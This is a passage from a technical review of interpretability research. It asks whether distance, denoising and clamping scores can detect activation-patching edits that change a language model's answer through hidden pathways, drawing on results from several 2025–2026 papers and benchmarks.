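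Nobody seems to have published such a test on a transformer's hidden states. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites the diffusion model and compares several detectors of misleading edits, but none of them uses a diffusion loss.

The Gaussian case again shows what to expect. If l is a vector's displacement from the mean along a direction with variance λ, that direction contributes

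(π/4) · (√λ + l²/√λ)

to the expected loss, before averaging over directions. The Mahalanobis distance divides l² by λ, whereas this score divides it by √λ, so it gives less weight to directions in which hidden states hardly vary.

Like the Mahalanobis distance, the score would need both a lower and an upper limit, because a vector exactly at the mean has half the typical loss.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, score single hidden states, but to compare two labels for the same state rather than to measure whether the state is typical. Their flow model also takes a text description, the layer and the position as inputs. To decide whether a text is toxic, they move its hidden state part of the way towards noise and back, once under each candidate label, and choose the label with the smaller reconstruction error.

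The error would also be a poor measure of typicality. An exact calculation would retrace its path and return every vector to its starting point, so the error would be zero under any label. The score must therefore come from the numerical error of taking a limited number of steps, and it isn't an estimate of how likely the vector is. It may still be useful for classification, since the size of that error can differ between labels.

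### Denoising scores in other settings

The idea of detecting unusual hidden states through denoising is older than these models. In *State-Reification Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019) added denoisers to recurrent and image-recognition networks to pull unusual hidden states back towards those seen in training. Their denoising autoencoder receives a vector with added noise and predicts the clean one. When the noise is very small, its correction points in the direction where data density rises fastest. They note that this holds only near the data, because training rarely includes points far from it.

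In one experiment, they used the denoiser to detect atypical hidden states. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, then let it continue from its own output. Its hidden states should become less typical as its text drifts from real text. The denoiser's average error was 103% of its error on real text after 50 generated characters, 112% after 180 and 134% after 300.

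This is the closest existing evidence that a denoising error can track how unusual a network's hidden states are. But the figures are averages and don't show how often the score would be correct for a single vector. A 3% difference could easily be smaller than the variation between ordinary hidden states.

Evidence from data other than hidden states is mixed. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) used the error of a single denoising step to detect anomalies in three standard datasets, and reports that this method matched or beat earlier detectors on all of them. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) found low detection accuracy with a diffusion model in a reinforcement-learning task. The model's predicted noise had nearly the same overall distribution for normal inputs and for inputs with added Gaussian noise, though the paper notes that errors on individual inputs might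 still separate the two.

Switching from a denoising error to an exact likelihood wouldn't necessarily help. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which likelihood scores from generative models were not enough to detect off-distribution inputs.

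## Whether distance scores identify misleading interventions

Researchers edit hidden states mainly to learn how a model reaches its answers. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state, or part of one, with the matching vector from another text. If a vector from "The key near the cabinet" makes a model continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are", they infer that the model reads grammatical number from that vector. But the edit may have triggered computation that never happens on ordinary text, in which case the expected answer is poor evidence about how the model normally works.

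Such edits seem likely to produce unusual hidden states, so a distance score might be able to flag them.

### Mixing coordinates of real hidden states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how SAE reconstruction and two other common edits change hidden states in Llama-based models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average hidden states of two conditions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation R, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between two texts, and rotates back:

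h_edited = R⁻¹((I − D) R h_target + D R h_source)

Here D selects the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts R until the swap produces the answer that the researcher expects.

The comparison used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the vectors in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three edits, the edited states were further from real ones than two sets of real states were from each other. Grant and colleagues didn't measure swaps of whole hidden states, which insert a real vector by definition, although that vector may not fit its new context.

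A partial swap can leave the data region even though every number in the result comes from a real hidden state. Suppose real states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we copy the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r), we get (r, r), which lies outside the disc because its length is r√2. If the states are spread evenly over the disc, about one random swap in ten lands outside it.

Grant and colleagues also prove that very few regions contain the result of every such swap. Swaps can build any vector t for which each value tᵢ occurs as coordinate i of some real state. We start with a state that has t₁, copy in t₂ from a state that has it, then t₃, and so on. If no swap ever leaves the region, t must be inside it, so the region must contain every combination of individually possible values. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of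 its points, it is a box with its sides along the axes.

Real hidden states don't fill a box, because their coordinates are correlated. If two Gaussian coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, taking each from a different state removes the correlation and raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance from 2 to about 10.5. The theorem also applies to DAS, with a box along the rotated axes. It doesn't establish how often or how far a swap leaves the region.

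### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A hidden state can leave the data region without affecting the result. Let ψ be everything the model computes after the edit. Grant and colleagues propose that a displacement v is harmless to many claims about ψ if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every real state x in a chosen set

For example, v may lie in a direction that no later block reads. A divergence is called pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that stays inactive on real states but affects the output after the edit. Activating a hidden pathway undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism, but not necessarily a claim that an edit is enough to control its behaviour.

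Their worked example is a small network with three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive. The data contain two vectors of class A and two of class B, and the edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B vectors.

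| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits produce the answer "A". The first does so only through unit 3, which no real vector activates.

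Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if we move the edited vector to the nearest mixture of real A vectors, and conclude that divergence caused the effect. But that mixture is the average of class A, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either. This projection also cancels the second edit, which used only a unit that real A vectors use. Projection onto mixtures therefore doesn't distinguish the two edits in this network.

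A hidden pathway may also go unnoticed until the context changes, so testing a few prompts could easily miss it. In an extended version of the network, the first edited vector gives "A" in some contexts, but in others it gives a third answer, "C", which no real vector would produce there.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty on the distance between each edited state and the average of real states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In 30 runs on synthetic data, divergence explained 73% of the variance in how accurately the learned swap worked on new classes. However, the runs used three different training objectives, which may have affected divergence and accuracy separately. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

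### A benchmark with planted pathways

To evaluate a detector, we need to know which edits are misleading, and in an ordinary model we don't. Liu and Chen therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input to a feed-forward block two or four layers after the edit, at the last token of the prompt, and u is a direction of length 1. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit's output is then exactly zero on all of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. The unit becomes active only if an edit pushes x further along u than any prompt does.

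They planted 24 units at a time. Half had directions in which x varies a lot, and half had directions in which it hardly varies. An overshoot of one standard deviation changed the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities) by about 3. There were four kinds of pathway:

| Pathway | Destination of its output |
|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly towards output tokens |
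| Hijack | One existing feed-forward unit |
| Distributed | 64 existing units |
| In-range | 128 existing units, each kept within its natural range |

The benchmark's two tasks are subject–verb agreement, as in the example with the keys, and continuing prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The edits included swaps of whole hidden states, mean differences at up to five times their normal strength, and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

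They compared each intervention's answer with the pathways on and off, and used two labels. An intervention is "pathway-dominated" if the pathways supply more than half of the margin between the two answers. It is a "wrong-mechanism success" if it produces the intended answer but the answer flips when the pathways are off. The second label matters more because researchers normally draw conclusions only from interventions that work.

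### Distances among successful edits

The table shows how well two distances distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from other successful edits. Each range covers the average AUROCs for the four kinds of pathway.

| Model | Task | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.60–0.73 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.68–0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.44–0.69 |
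| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47–0.53 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.40–0.61 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.32–0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.28–0.32 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and local-PCA distance (the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest real states) both did worse than guessing in every model, with scores from 0.21 to 0.46. Neither scored above 0.62 on either task.

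The Mahalanobis distance was useful in GPT-2, near chance on agreement in the Pythia models, and mostly below chance in Qwen. The Qwen result depends partly on the averaging method. When Liu and Chen ranked the scores within each configuration and then pooled them, Qwen's gender scores rose to between 0.49 and 0.58. Either way, a researcher with a new model couldn't know in advance whether a large Mahalanobis distance was a warning sign.

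They also tested a procedure from Grant and colleagues that combines distance with behaviour. It takes the part of the edited state that lies off the local flat surface, adds that part to 32 real states, and measures the largest change in output. Its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. In a small synthetic network, with thresholds that caught 90% of the pernicious cases, it wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, while the three distances flagged 93% to nearly 100%.

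### Why the closer vector can be the misleading one

Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking edit can switch the model's answer through a planted pathway, while switching it through the model's normal mechanism often takes a larger edit. Suppose we add a mean difference at strength α, and distance from the data grows with α. The normal mechanism switches the answer once α exceeds 1, but a planted pathway activates at α = 0.6 and switches it immediately.

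Edits between 0.6 and 1 then succeed only because of the pathway, while edits above 1 would succeed without it. Every misleading success is closer to the data than every genuine one, so distance has an AUROC of 0 for identifying misleading successes.

This reversal is partly due to the choice of label. An edit at a strength of 3 might get most of its margin from the pathway, which would make it pathway-dominated. But it wouldn't be a wrong-mechanism success, because the answer would stay the same without the pathway. This helps explain why nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 at detecting pathway-dominated edits among all interventions, successful or not.

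We therefore can't simply reverse the score and treat closeness as suspicious. The reversed pattern depends on the benchmark's mix of edit strengths and could disappear in an experiment that applies every edit at the same strength.

The example also shows that a score based only on the edited vector can't always distinguish misleading interventions from sound ones. If two models differ only in their later layers, the same vector can work through the normal mechanism in one and through a hidden pathway in the other, yet it gets the same score in both. Correcting edited states with a diffusion model has the same limit, since it makes a state more typical without testing how the later layers use it.

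### Clamping later units to their normal range

Liu and Chen propose Hidden-Pathway Contribution, a test of the later computation. They first run the model on ordinary benchmark prompts and, separately for each answer, record the range of each later feed-forward unit's values at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. They then run the edited model and note its answer and margin.

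Next, they repeat the edited run but force every unit that leaves its range for that answer back to the nearest limit. They do this layer by layer, so each layer receives the corrected output of the layers before it. The score is the loss of margin relative to a typical one:

score = max(0, margin − clamped margin) / median natural margin

The clamped margin is negative if the answer flips. For example, if the median natural margin is 4 and clamping changes an edit's margin from 3 to −1, the score is 1. A displacement that does not change any later block's output scores zero, however far it moves the hidden state.

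The next table gives the AUROC for the same wrong-mechanism successes. The "visible" pathways are the silent, hijack and distributed ones, which can push individual units outside their range.

| Model | Task | Visible pathways | In-range pathways | In-range, with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
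| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The test scores 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways, far better than the distances, but the benchmark favours it. A silent unit's natural range contains only zero, so clamping sets it to zero, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check. The pooled scores are lower in GPT-2, at 0.68 to 0.77 for visible pathways on the gender task.

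In-range pathways are the harder test because each unit keeps a normal value and only the combination is abnormal. Clamping is weak here for the reason given in the proof about swapped coordinates. Limits on individual units still allow many combinations that real inputs never produce.

Liu and Chen try to detect such combinations by projecting each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest real activations with the same answer, then clamping. This raised the score in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. None of their detectors was reliably better than guessing on the gender task in Qwen.

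Small differences between these scores mean little. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics card reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the AUROC of clamping from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Searching for an edit that works

DAS is especially vulnerable because it searches for whatever swap produces the expected answer. Liu and Chen trained it on models with visible pathways and found that 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. The search seems to use a planted pathway more often when the model's own signal is weaker.

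They then barred DAS from the 32 directions in which hidden states vary most and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, the restricted search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and at least three-quarters of those successes were pathway-dominated. High accuracy in such a search is therefore not good evidence that the model normally uses the subspace the search finds.

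In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers largely fixed the unrestricted search. On the gender task, the share of successes that were pathway-dominated fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Under the restricted search, the penalty made success rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes on the gender task were still pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen didn't test the penalty on larger models.

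### Unmodified models

The planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often real models contain similar pathways. Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the same four models without planted pathways, and counted a success as suspicious if it lost more than one typical margin. For every ordinary edit, in every model and task, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious. Swaps of whole hidden states produced no suspicious successes.

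This is good evidence only against visible pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway was visible, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range.

The only substantial exception came from the restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, which excluded one direction of high variance and the direction DAS had already found. There, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender were suspicious, all from edits at the last token in layer 20. Under the same restriction in Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes across three tasks was suspicious, so the success of a restricted search doesn't by itself indicate a hidden pathway. The genuine signal may extend beyond the excluded directions.

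The suspicious edits in Qwen were 2.5 to 7 times further from the real states, by local-PCA distance, than whole-state swaps at the same site. This is the opposite of the pattern with planted pathways. Whole-state swaps are a very lenient comparison because they insert real vectors, but distance may still help detect naturally occurring cases. Liu and Chen call the suspicious edits candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which would distort the measured loss.

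Another limitation is that Liu and Chen took the natural ranges from the same templated prompts that they edited. A unit's value may fall outside its range for sentences about keys and cabinets but still be common in news articles or computer code. "Hidden" here means unused on the benchmark prompts, which is a much weaker claim than unused on all text. The test also covers only feed-forward units at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

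### Comparing an edit with natural variation

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used a simpler check. To rule out that their edits merely disrupted the model, they checked that the resulting shifts were no larger than the natural differences between pairs of trials. They were studying how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer, and found evidence that the model stores the relevant information at the line break right after the answer. Their edits steered the hidden state there, replaced it with an average, swapped it between questions, and restored its original value after the answer was corrupted.

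Two of the four edits would probably pass this check whatever their effect. Swapping states between trials shifts a state by a natural difference between two trials. Replacing a state with the mean typically shifts it about 71% as far, because for any distribution, the average squared distance from a state to the mean is half the average squared distance between two independent states. Yet in a Gaussian with thousands of dimensions, practically no sample lands near the mean, although the density is highest there. Measuring the shift by cosine similarity or length wouldn't help, because the mean of closely aligned states is typically more similar to each of them than they are to one another, and almost as long.

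The study's controls are more convincing than the distance check. Edits at the next token caused shifts of similar size but had almost no effect on confidence. Swapping in a state from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating for a high-confidence one, while a swap between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. Disruption alone can't easily explain this pattern. The controls don't rule out a hidden pathway that responds specifically to confidence, but the results of whole-state swaps in unmodified models make one less likely.

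### A Mahalanobis check in a software library

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes a distance check in a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library patches the output of an attention or feed-forward block between a preferred and a rejected answer, then measures the change in score and the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from clean data. When the activation is far from the clean data, the library labels the divergence harmless if the patch has little effect on the score and pernicious if the effect is large.

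This rule treats every distant patch with a large effect as suspicious, but genuine successes also have large effects. Among successful edits, the effect is always large, so the rule reduces to Mahalanobis distance alone. Liu and Chen found AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.82 in that comparison. The rule also never flags a misleading edit that lies close to the data.

The threshold for "far" has to depend on the number of dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of the reward models that Nadaf tested, a typical distance for Gaussian data is about 64, so a limit of 2 would flag almost everything. If we divide the distance by 64 to make a typical value 1, a limit of 2 is very lenient, because moving a vector 100 standard deviations along one direction would raise the scaled distance only to about 1.9.

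The covariance would also be hard to estimate because the experiments used only about 695 preference pairs per model, which give about 1,390 samples if each answer supplies one activation.

The size of an intervention's effect may be a better warning that it is misleading than its distance score. In one of Nadaf's examples, patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.3, although the preferred and rejected answers to such questions typically differ by about 6.4. Nadaf attributes this to the importance of early layers, which later layers can't compensate for. But the patch also copies outputs position by position between answers with different wording, so many tokens receive the output for another word. An effect nearly five times the typical difference suggests that the patch disrupted the model's processing of the text, rather than only transferring a preference from one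 answer to the other.
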